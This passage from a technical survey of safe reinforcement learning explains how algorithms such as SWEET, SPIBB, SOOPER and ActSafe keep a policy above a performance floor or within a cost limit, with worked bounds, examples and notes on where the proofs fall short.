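3. Otherwise, consider all policies whose predicted cost plus U is within the limit.
4. Run the one with the largest U, since the model knows least about it.
5. Stop once even the largest U is small.

Later users may choose a reward whose best policy would have exceeded the cost limit during exploration, or they may set a different limit. SWEET therefore has to learn about policies it was never allowed to run, and it does so through mixtures with the baseline policy. Suppose that running an unsafe policy in 10% of episodes and the baseline in the rest would stay within the limit on average. Huang and colleagues design the uncertainty measure U so that its value for this mixture is at least a tenth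 of its value for the unsafe policy. Once U is below 0.001 for every safe policy, including the mixture, it must be below 0.01 for the unsafe one.

As with EpsMix, a safe mixture can still lead to some costly episodes.

### What "nearly no additional" means

The paper's title refers to how the required number of episodes grows with the size of the problem and the accuracy ε. Safe exploration does not change that growth, but it can multiply the number of episodes by a large factor, which depends on Δ, the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. Huang and colleagues scale rewards and costs so that neither can exceed 1 per episode.

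Take a problem with ten states (S), four actions (A) and five steps per episode (H). Let ε = 0.05, κ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, and suppose that the smallest gap under any limit someone might set later, Δmin, is also 0.1. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Requirement | Bound | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | HS²A/ε² | 800,000 |
| Limit during exploration only | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/ε² + 1/κ²) | 160 million |
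| Limit during exploration and another one later | (HS²A/Δ²)(1/(ε²Δmin²) + 1/κ²) | 8 billion |

The limit during exploration raises the bound 200-fold, and an additional limit on the final policy raises it 10,000-fold. The claim in the title is much closer to the truth when the limit is loose. If Δ = 0.5 and κ = 0.25, exploring safely raises the bound only about fourfold. These are all upper bounds, so they don't prove that a safe learner has to collect this much data, but they also don't show that safety requires little extra data when the baseline is close to the limit.

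For problems with very many states, Huang and colleagues describe another version of SWEET that learns a small set of features. κ matters more in this version because the bound on the number of episodes includes a term proportional to 1/κ⁴, so halving a small margin can require 16 times as many episodes.

### Finding the best action safely

Sometimes the company or laboratory only needs to know which option is best, not an accurate value for the others. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study this problem for drug trials. A scientist wants to find the most effective of several drugs, each at its highest safe dose. The probability that every patient receives a safe dose must be high. The scientist knows a low, safe starting dose for each drug but not how far the dose can safely be raised.

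In the simplest version, both the benefit and the side effects are proportional to the dose. In each round, the algorithm gives every remaining drug at the highest dose it has shown to be safe, estimates the side effects per unit of dose, and uses a cautious version of that estimate to raise the dose. It drops a drug when even an optimistic estimate of the most benefit that drug can safely give is below a cautious estimate of the most another drug can safely give.

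Suppose the limit on side effects is 1 and a drug causes 0.1 per unit, so the highest safe dose is 10. If the starting dose is 1 and the estimates happen to be exactly right, the algorithm raises the dose to 1.7, then 4.0, 7.6 and 9.2. The first increase is small because the effects of a low dose are hard to distinguish from noise. Higher doses have clearer effects, so the estimate becomes more precise with each round.

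Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of patients. For each inferior drug i, it is proportional to

(1 + ρ*² + ρᵢ²)/Δᵢ²,

where ρ is a drug's benefit per unit of side effects, the star marks the best drug, and Δᵢ is the difference in benefit at the highest safe doses. An ordinary search for the best option needs about 1/Δᵢ². The other two terms come from having to find out where the safe doses end. If ρ is 3 for both drugs, approximately, they make the bound 19 times as large. The algorithm nearly matches the lower bound when the drugs are hard to tell apart. It also has a start-up term that grows like 1/γ⁸, where γ is the limit on side effects. That is harmless for γ = 1 but reaches 100 million for γ = 0.1.

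A second algorithm assumes only that benefits never fall as the dose rises and that side effects always rise, with a known limit on how fast they rise. But it must be allowed to exceed the safety limit slightly.

*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to options that share features. One example in the paper is a telephone company that wants the best way to divide power among its base stations while maintaining a minimum quality of service. The algorithm first tries all options at an intensity known to be safe, until it has enough data to raise the intensity of some of them. This required first phase adds a term to the number of trials needed.

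Both methods depend on being able to try an option at low strength before trying it at full strength, as with a dose or a power level. A web page can't be tried this way because each visitor either sees it or doesn't.

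## Certifying a new policy from logged data before it is run

Off-policy evaluation gives an estimate of a new policy's value, but to keep a performance floor, a company also needs to know how far that estimate could be wrong. It can then improve its policy in a repeating cycle:

1. Run a logging policy that meets the floor. Record every situation, action and reward, and the probability with which the policy chose the action.
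2. Learn a candidate policy from some of the records.
3. Use the other records to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value.
4. Run the candidate if the bound is at or above the floor. Otherwise keep the current policy and collect more data.

Suppose Zonlex's floor is 0.45 clicks per visitor, and importance sampling on 10,000 test records gives an estimate of 0.55 for the candidate. The weighted clicks lie between 0 and b, the largest possible weight. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 95% confidence, a lower bound of

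estimate − b√(ln 20 / 2n).

If no weight can exceed 5, the bound is 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49, and the candidate passes. If weights can reach 20, the bound drops to 0.55 − 0.24 = 0.31, and the candidate fails and would need about 60,000 records to pass with the same estimate. For a candidate that always shows one new page, the largest weight is 5 if the logging policy showed that page to 20% of visitors, and 20 if it showed it to 5%. Whether a good candidate passes depends heavily on the policy that collected the data.

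### Long episodes

Importance weights multiply over an episode, so if a candidate policy is 1.5 times as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 actions, the episode's weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If rewards add up to between 0 and 1 per episode, the Hoeffding lower bound on the candidate's expected return is about −40 with 10,000 episodes. Narrowing the gap between the estimate and this bound to 0.1 would take 1.7 billion episodes.

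Huge importance weights are very rare, but the possibility of them can make a lower bound on the candidate policy's value too loose to be useful. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) limits their effect by replacing every weighted return above a cap c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the candidate's value. The bound is loose if the cap is too high, because the capped returns still have a wide range, or too low, because too much reward is discarded. The method picks the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculates the bound from the rest, because choosing the cap on the same data would invalidate the bound.

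One test used 100,000 episodes of a simulated car climbing a hill, with 20 steps each. A weighted return could in theory reach about 10^9.4, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the mean. Capping the weighted returns gave a lower bound of 0.154, and a cap of around 100 worked best.

### Choosing a candidate without fooling the test

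If a company tests two bad policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. A learning algorithm in effect compares thousands of policies. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore uses a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. The search favours policies that are predicted to pass, because even a very good policy can't be certified if the logged data contains too little evidence about it.

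The user sets the floor and δ, the allowed probability of returning a policy below it. Thomas and colleagues compared the capped bound with two approximate ones. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In the car problem, the capped bound approved an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 when the search also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. The bootstrap could do so after as few as 50. All the methods approved bad policies in fewer than 0.6% of cases, well below the permitted 5%, but only the capped bound has a guarantee that holds for any number of episodes.

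Each repetition of the cycle is another chance to approve a bad policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A company that plans ten rounds can use δ = 0.005 in each to keep the total at 0.05, which makes Hoeffding's margin only a third wider. In the example with weights up to 5, the candidate would still pass, with a bound of 0.47.

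### Certifying by betting

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted rewards. The empirical Bernstein inequality, on which the capped bound is based, also uses their variance. More recent methods treat certification as a series of bets. The company starts with one unit of imaginary money and uses each new record to bet that the candidate is above the floor, at odds that give no expected profit if it isn't. If the candidate is at or below the floor, the money has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The company can therefore check after every record and approve the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20 units.

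*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) shows that this bettor should also bet on which actions the logging policy will take. When a visitor sees the old page, the weighted click is 0 and the bettor loses money, although the visit reveals nothing about the new page. Since the company knows the logging probabilities, it can cancel that loss with a fair bet on which page each visitor will see.

The table applies these methods to a candidate policy that always shows one new page. The page's click rate is 0.55, and the floor is 0.45. The betting figures assume the best possible stakes, which a real method has to learn.

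| Method | Records needed, weights up to 5 | Records needed, weights up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3,700 | 60,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2,600 | 11,100 |
| Betting on weighted clicks | 1,300 | 5,600 |
| Betting on weighted clicks and on logged actions | 750 | 3,000 |

Wang proves that any valid method needs at least ln(1/δ)/K* episodes on average to approve a candidate policy. K* measures how much the logs differ from the most similar logs possible if the candidate were no better than the logging policy. On small simulated problems, Wang's method typically needed 1.1 to 1.6 times this minimum. Methods in the style of the 2015 bound needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as Wang's, or never approved the candidate.

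These savings depend on keeping detailed records. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) studies certificates for quantiles, such as the level that all but the worst few outcomes exceed. It shows that discarding records of which actions led to rare failures can weaken a certificate enough to change the deployment decision.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

A test of the whole candidate can reject it because of a few uncertain states, even if it clearly improves on the baseline everywhere else. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, address this by building a set of plausible models from the data and comparing both policies within each model. They look for the policy π that maximises

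the smallest value of V(π) − V0 over all plausible models.

Suppose the candidate earns 1 in the first step and the baseline earns 0, and both then enter the same poorly understood state, worth anything from −10 to 10. Bounding the two policies separately means comparing the candidate's worst case of −9 with the baseline's best case of 10, so the candidate fails even though it is better by exactly 1 whatever that state is worth. Bounding the difference directly avoids this problem, and Cheng's bound on the difference between an action's reward and the floor relies on the same idea.

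Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes the model is exactly right about the baseline's actions. This is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, because the logs then contain plenty of data on that action. But Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, who proposed a simpler method, pointed out that the approximation ignores all uncertainty about transitions if the baseline has some chance of taking every action.

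### SPIBB: copy the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) builds caution into the learning step. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in each state in the logged data. If an action has fewer than N records in a state, the new policy must take it there with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records.

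Here is an example for one state, with N = 20:

| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 500 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 12 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Action C looks best, but only 12 records support that, so SPIBB leaves its probability unchanged. A variant can reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not increase it. Here it would drop D and give B a probability of 0.9. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

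For the original, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least V0 − ζ, where

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − estimated improvement.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Vmax is the largest possible value. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ. The guarantee is an absolute margin, but it was too loose to be useful in the main experiment, which used a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest value of 1. With N = 5 and δ = 0.05, the part before the minus sign is about 256. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SPIBB was safe in these experiments, and the case for using it rests on their results.

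Laroche and colleagues ran the grid experiment 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs. The baseline's value was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary learning from the logs improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain only one or two examples of them, and a chance good outcome can make the learner overrate the action. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, except with a low N and only ten episodes of data. On random problems with 50 states and a strong baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by this measure.

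A neural-network version of SPIBB, tested on a simulated helicopter, counts similar situations together because exact states rarely repeat. With 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps, an ordinary network did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version improved the average and, when N was at least 8, also improved the worst 10% of runs.

### Later work on SPIBB

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital may not have for its doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from how often each action appears in the logs. This adds an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. In the paper's experiments, using the estimated baseline worked almost as well as using the true one.

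The threshold N is also crude. If N is 20, the policy can't change the probability of an action with 19 records but can freely change that of an action with 20. Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, lets the policy change the probability of every action a little, as long as the changes, each multiplied by the uncertainty about that action, stay within a limit. *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Scholl, 2021) found errors in the theory, showed that the published safety bounds don't apply to the original algorithms, and added restrictions that restore a guarantee. The original algorithms still performed safely in Scholl's tests, so here too the experiments are better evidence of safety than the original theorem was.

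Recent papers keep SPIBB's basic rule. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the problem to reduce the data needed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which restricts the policy to actions that are unlikely to lead to danger.

### Testing after every search query

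A search engine has a huge number of possible actions because each action is a ranked list of documents. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposes the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) for such systems. SEA updates a candidate policy after every query while the current policy keeps running. It switches to the candidate once the candidate's lower confidence bound is at least as high as the current policy's upper bound. The new policy then produces different rankings and so collects different data.

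SEA's guarantee limits the probability of a bad switch to 10% at any one time, but SEA runs the test after every query, and the errors can add up over millions of tests. SEA also weakens the guarantee by testing each candidate on the same data that trained it, a problem Thomas and colleagues avoid by splitting their data. Jagerman and colleagues nevertheless observed no bad switches.

The experiments simulated ten million queries on three datasets and scored each ranking from 0 to 1. When clicks were a reliable sign of relevance, SEA beat the baseline by an average of 0.10 per query on one dataset, compared with 0.12 for a method that learned without protection. SEA's final ranker scored 0.43, against 0.35 for a ranker trained only on the baseline's logs.

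At the other extreme, users clicked almost at random, on 40% of irrelevant documents and 60% of the most relevant ones. SEA never switched from the baseline on any of the three datasets, so it matched the baseline's performance. The unprotected method ended up 0.014 per query below the baseline on one dataset, but 0.08 and 0.04 above it on the other two. A version of SEA without confidence bounds got the same results, so the bounds were apparently not what prevented it from switching. The baseline's noisy logs didn't produce a candidate that looked better.

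### Checking a cumulative floor without a model

SEA compares one policy with another and keeps no exploration budget. COPTIMIST, the algorithm in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, uses logged data to check the usual cumulative floor. It works like Conservative UCB, except that it chooses among whole policies and gets its lower bounds from off-policy evaluation.

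COPTIMIST keeps the weights small by dividing an episode's probability under the new policy by its average probability under all the policies run so far. If the new policy produced a tenth of the past episodes, no weight can exceed 10, however long the episodes are. The method also caps the weights. It needs no model of how states follow each other, so it works with continuous states, such as a car's position and speed.

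The proof that the floor holds requires every policy under consideration to overlap sufficiently with the mixture of earlier ones. Under this assumption, the regret from running the baseline grows only logarithmically. On a small grid, COPTIMIST stayed above the floor but had higher regret than a method that builds a model. On the car problem, with a tolerated loss of 50%, it stayed above the floor and learned almost as well as the unprotected version. However, the proven confidence margins were so wide that the experimenters limited them to a hand-picked value of 20, when the baseline's value was only 17. Learning took more than 5,000 episodes without a suitable limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version with limited margins.

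### When caution prevents certification

All these methods can get stuck on a cautious policy. Such a policy tries few new actions, so its logs provide little evidence about better policies, and none of those can then pass the test.

Wang describes exactly when this happens. If the logging policy never takes some of the candidate's actions, no amount of data can certify the candidate unless it would still win if all those actions had the worst possible reward. The same reasoning applies to a performance floor. If Zonlex has only ever shown the old page, it can certify only candidates that show a new page to at most 10% of visitors, as the manager's A/B test does. If the company tolerates no loss, it can't show the new page to anyone, so it learns nothing about that page.

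The tolerated loss therefore allows Zonlex to collect data on a new page before certifying it. If 1,000 of 10,000 visitors have seen the page and 55% of those 1,000 have clicked, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.51 on its click rate. Zonlex can then show the page to everyone. When there are many possible actions, the logging designs described earlier allocate the same tolerated loss to the actions that provide the most useful data.

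Long episodes call for a different approach, in which the company chooses a policy at random once per episode and runs the candidate from start to finish in 10% of episodes. No importance weight can then exceed 10, so Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 episodes for a margin of 0.1, compared with 1.7 billion when weights can reach 3,300. But the candidate's episodes run an uncertified policy throughout, as under EpsMix, and the data may be of little use for judging other candidates.

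Improving a policy in small steps also helps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluating a policy requires data only on the situations that policy reaches, not on those the best policy would reach. A company can therefore certify a slightly better policy, run it, and use the new data to certify the next one. In the car problem, Thomas and colleagues' method scored about 0.6 when it learned once from 200 episodes, and between 0.7 and 0.86 when it updated the policy along the way. Progress can still stall if every route to a much better policy passes through worse ones, or if the new policy stops trying alternatives. SEA, for instance, is not guaranteed to explore beyond its initial policy.

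The remaining option is to make up for missing data with assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) uses a learned model of the environment to get approximate bounds from less data, and *PERRY* (2025) combines real records with synthetic ones. Wang calculates that if an assumption about the environment makes certification ten times as fast but fails in the least favourable way, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has about a 74% chance of approving a policy that is no better than the old one.

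## Keeping the floor with neural networks and physical systems

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a learner can't keep separate counts for every state. It needs a model that predicts what happens in states it has never visited, and for complex systems that model is usually a neural network. Most of the proofs described so far don't cover neural networks, because they start from intervals that contain the truth with a known probability. Formulas for such intervals exist when there are finitely many states or when rewards are weighted sums of known features, but not for a neural network's predictions.

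### Calibrated models

Suppose that after n episodes a model predicts the next state as μₙ(s, a) and reports an uncertainty σₙ(s, a). The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a) for every state s, action a and episode n,

where f(s, a) is the true next state apart from random noise, and βₙ is a known multiplier.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, meets this condition if f is regular enough. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem that supplies βₙ when a measure of f's complexity is below a limit B. Someone has to choose B from knowledge of the system, because a finite set of observations can't rule out sudden changes between them.

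With neural networks, the usual substitute for σ is the spread of predictions from an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. These predictions can be close together and still be wrong. Suppose a car is travelling faster than in any of the training data, and five networks predict that it will stop within 1.9 to 2.1 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If it actually needs 3 metres, the interval includes that distance only if β is more than 14. Engineers can rescale the intervals until 90% of them contain the outcome on test data, but that rate is an average and applies only to situations like those in the test data. A safety proof needs the intervals to hold in unfamiliar situations too.

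### SOOPER: handing control back to a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, an algorithm that limits the expected total cost of every episode, such as damage from collisions. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy, the prior, that already meets the limit. The prior can come from a simulator or stored data. SOOPER can fall back on the prior at any step, whereas CUCRL2 decides whether to use its baseline before each stretch of steps.

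Before each step, an exploratory policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take this action and then follow the prior. If the total is below the limit, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise the prior takes control until the episode ends. Here is an example with a limit of 10, ignoring discounting:

| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic cost of the action, then the prior | Total | In control |
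|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | exploratory policy |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | exploratory policy |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 | prior |

SOOPER rejects the action with the total of 11. It can still hand over to the prior in time, because the check at step 2 had already shown that the prior could finish the episode with an expected total of at most 7. After any action that passes the test, the prior can still take over safely.

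To get the pessimistic estimate, SOOPER simulates the prior in its learned model and adds λσ to the cost of each step. The proof uses

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m)β/ω,

where γ is the discount factor, m is the number of state variables and ω is the standard deviation of the noise. C is the highest possible cost per step or a constant of the Gaussian process, whichever is larger. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and ω = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 5.9 to the cost of a step that can't really cost more than 1, and the prior would keep control until the model was extremely accurate. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat λ as an adjustable setting. Higher values kept costs within the limit more consistently, and lower values earned more reward.

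The exploratory policy learns inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would hand over to the prior, and the policy receives the least reward that the prior would plausibly earn from there. The policy learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Over time, this makes the pessimistic estimates less pessimistic, so more actions pass the test.

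### What SOOPER guarantees and how it performed

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They assume that the model is calibrated, that the noise is Gaussian, that rewards, costs and the system's behaviour change no faster than known rates, and that the prior is safe from the start of an episode. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

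They also prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the system. Average regret per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). If Γ stayed at 10 and no episode could earn more than 1, the bound would be uninformative for the first 10 million episodes, ignoring constants.

The version of SOOPER that Wendl and colleagues ran uses an ensemble of neural networks. Nobody has proved that the ensemble's uncertainty is calibrated, so the evidence for this version's safety is experimental. In five simulated tasks, the prior came from a simulator with different physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did. It also stayed within the limit when random disturbances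 changed its actions by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, although the proof doesn't cover this kind of noise.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so harder collisions counted for more. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout, though individual repetitions may have exceeded it. In another experiment, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit.

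A good prior also speeds up learning. When the researchers halved the size of the target in a navigation task, a version that fell back on a simple braking rule stayed safe but learned more slowly. Versions that didn't start their exploratory policy from the prior failed to converge within 200 episodes.

### ActSafe: reducing uncertainty first

ActSafe also assumes a calibrated model and at least one policy known to be safe, but it explores before it pursues reward. For a set number of episodes, it ignores reward and runs the policy expected to visit the most uncertain states, choosing only from policies that stay within the cost limit under every plausible model. The new data rule out some of the plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. ActSafe then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

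Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit in expectation and the final policy is nearly the best that ActSafe could safely reach. In the proof, the number of exploratory episodes includes the factor T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode and ε is the permitted error. With 100 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a permitted error of 10, this factor is 10 billion.

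The ActSafe paper describes the algorithm in its proof as difficult to implement in continuous spaces, so its experiments use two approximations. The one closer to the theory uses Gaussian processes to model a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe. ActSafe earned less reward than the unsafe methods.

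The other version of ActSafe controls simulated robots from camera images with an ensemble of neural networks. For the first 200,000 steps of data collection, unsafe behaviour carries no penalty, because networks with random weights can't yet predict which actions are dangerous. These steps are less than 5% of the data, but a company with a performance floor would have to collect them in a simulator or under supervision. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than earlier methods. In three harder tasks with rare rewards, it broke the limit once.

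Both algorithms need the worst case over infinitely many plausible models, but can only approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead require a policy to be safe in every model in a finite sample. They prove that this method is safe with high probability under regularity conditions, and test it on a real robot. Their large-scale version again relies on an ensemble.

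### Using a cost limit as a reward floor

SOOPER and ActSafe limit a separate cost, but either can keep a reward floor if the cost of a step is the highest possible reward minus the actual reward. Suppose a step earns at most 1 and γ = 0.99, so an episode can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the baseline earns 60 and the tolerated loss is 10%, the floor is 54 and the cost limit is 100 − 54 = 46. With the baseline as the prior, SOOPER's test becomes

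reward so far + γᵗ × (least plausible reward from the action, then the baseline) > 54,

where t is the number of steps already taken and the reward so far is also discounted. This is a floor for each episode. It protects early rewards most, because a reward 100 steps later counts only 37% as much. ActSafe doesn't discount, so its limit would be T − F for a floor F. Its exploratory phase would then also have to earn at least F, whereas with a separate cost it may earn almost nothing.

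SOOPER's safety theorem covers such a floor, but its regret bound probably doesn't help. The bound seems to assume that, from every state, the prior policy's cost is no higher than the best policy's. If cost is just missing reward, a prior policy that meets this assumption is already optimal, so learning can't improve on it.

### Why pretrained policies get worse

Many systems learn a policy from stored data and then continue learning online, which is called offline-to-online learning. Performance often collapses soon after the switch. SPIBB avoids this by fixing its new policy before deployment, whereas the methods below keep updating the policy while it runs.

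Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, measure the drop as

(worst online performance − initial performance)/initial performance.

A fall in success rate from 60% to 15% is a relative change of −75%. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) subtract the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 online steps from the initial rate, which gives 45 percentage points for the same fall. Neither number shows how long the drop lasts, so a company can't use either to check whether it met a cumulative floor. Taking the minimum also exaggerates the drop when measurements are noisy. For example, in 50 tests of an unchanging policy with a 60% success rate, with 20 episodes per test, the lowest result would typically be about 35%.

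One cause is the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The stored data don't cover some states, so the critic's values there are arbitrary. If one of these values is too high, a single exploratory visit can make the actions leading to that state look good. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned with a standard online algorithm. On two of three simulated robots, performance fell to nearly random however good the initial policy was, so better initial policies lost more.

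A critic's values can also be too low. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied critics that had learned to give unfamiliar actions low values. Online learning then used those values as targets and spread them to other actions. In a simulated kitchen task, two methods fell to nearly zero success when the stored data were no longer available, and neither recovered. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also traces failures to diverging value estimates.

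The critic explains only part of the collapse. Cho and colleagues penalised changes to it, and the changes slowed, but the collapse still happened. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a problem in the policy. Some methods keep training a network to imitate the data. Once the stored data are gone, that network imitates the learner's recent, limited experience, so its actions become less varied and the critic gets less useful data. Freezing the network substantially improved three methods across seven groups of simulated tasks.

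### Methods that reduce the drop

Zhou and colleagues run the pretrained policy unchanged for 5,000 steps, then start online learning with the data collected. Performance still dips at first but recovers quickly. On a real robot arm that inserts pegs into holes, success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes spent collecting the initial data. These figures don't show how often the robot failed during those 18 minutes. Cho and colleagues later found that changing the length of this warm-up didn't reliably prevent a collapse in performance.

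Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, pretrain only the policy and start online learning with a new critic, which they first calibrate during a short warm-up. The new critic has no errors from the stored data, but it also starts without anything useful it could have learned from that data. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, starting with a pretrained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the stored data covered many situations, and made little difference in some other tasks.

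Automatic Jump Start, from Wang and colleagues, starts each episode with a cautious policy and ends it with an exploratory one, much like StepMix. It gives the exploratory policy more steps when the combined policy has a higher estimated value. Across nine pairs of robot and dataset, its performance dropped only slightly more on average than that of a cautious method, and its final improvement was similar to that of the standard online algorithm. Automatic Jump Start has no guarantee comparable to StepMix's, because it relies on an estimate with no margin for error, whereas StepMix requires a lower confidence bound to meet the floor.

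ANCHOR penalises the policy for moving away from the pretrained one and gradually reduces the penalty to zero. For a penalty weight β and estimated value Q, the ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

(pretrained probability) × exp(Q/β).

Suppose the pretrained policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the critic wrongly values B one point above A. The new policy chooses B 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the loss in reward also depends on how bad B is.

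In six simulated tasks, ANCHOR greatly reduced the early collapse and had the highest average success rate at the end. It helped most when the pretrained policy was already good. Cho and colleagues prove that the critic's average error changes little while the policy stays close to the pretrained one, but they call this an interpretation, not a convergence guarantee. The proof measures closeness in states the pretrained policy visits, whereas ANCHOR as implemented measures it in states from recent online data.

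Cho and colleagues also chose the best of 18 combinations of settings for each task. A company that tested those combinations on its real system would suffer the performance drops it was trying to avoid. Wang and colleagues compare such tuning to experimenting with a hospital's heating while patients are in the building.

The best amount of caution also depends on whether conditions have changed. In an experiment in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cautious policy did best on the original task and an optimistic one did best after the dynamics and rewards changed. The paper's method, HiP3, therefore keeps several policies and uses a bandit algorithm to choose among them at every step. HiP3's convergence proof covers the offline training of these policies, and its online choices have no performance floor.

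### A floor that doesn't depend on the network

SOOPER can also start from stored data. In a simulated navigation task, its prior came from two million recorded steps, and it stayed within the cost limit throughout online learning. For a company with a performance floor, this is stronger evidence than a smaller average drop would be, but the result still depends on the ensemble's uncertainty.

If every episode starts afresh and rewards are never negative, a company can avoid that dependence with an A/B test like Zonlex's. The test runs a frozen copy of the pretrained policy in 90% of episodes and the learning policy in the rest, so the expected loss can't exceed 10% of the frozen policy's expected reward, even if the learning policy earns nothing.

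To give the network more episodes, the company can freeze its current version and use that 10% to certify it. This works because Hoeffding's inequality holds regardless of how the network works inside. Since only one episode in ten goes to the network, a test of 1,000 episodes takes about 10,000 in total, which is easy for a website but slow for a robot.

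## Checking that the floor holds in operation

A proof that a learner stays above its floor applies only if its assumptions are true. Conservative UCB, for example, assumes that click rates don't change and that the value it is given for the old page is correct. If either assumption is false, the algorithm calculates the wrong budget, and its own records may not show the error because they rest on the same assumptions. A company therefore also has to measure how much it loses by using the learner.

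### Keeping a group on the baseline

The most direct way to check the floor is to keep a random share of visitors or episodes on the baseline for as long as the learner runs, and compare their average reward with that of the rest. Holidays, outages and advertising campaigns affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out of the difference.
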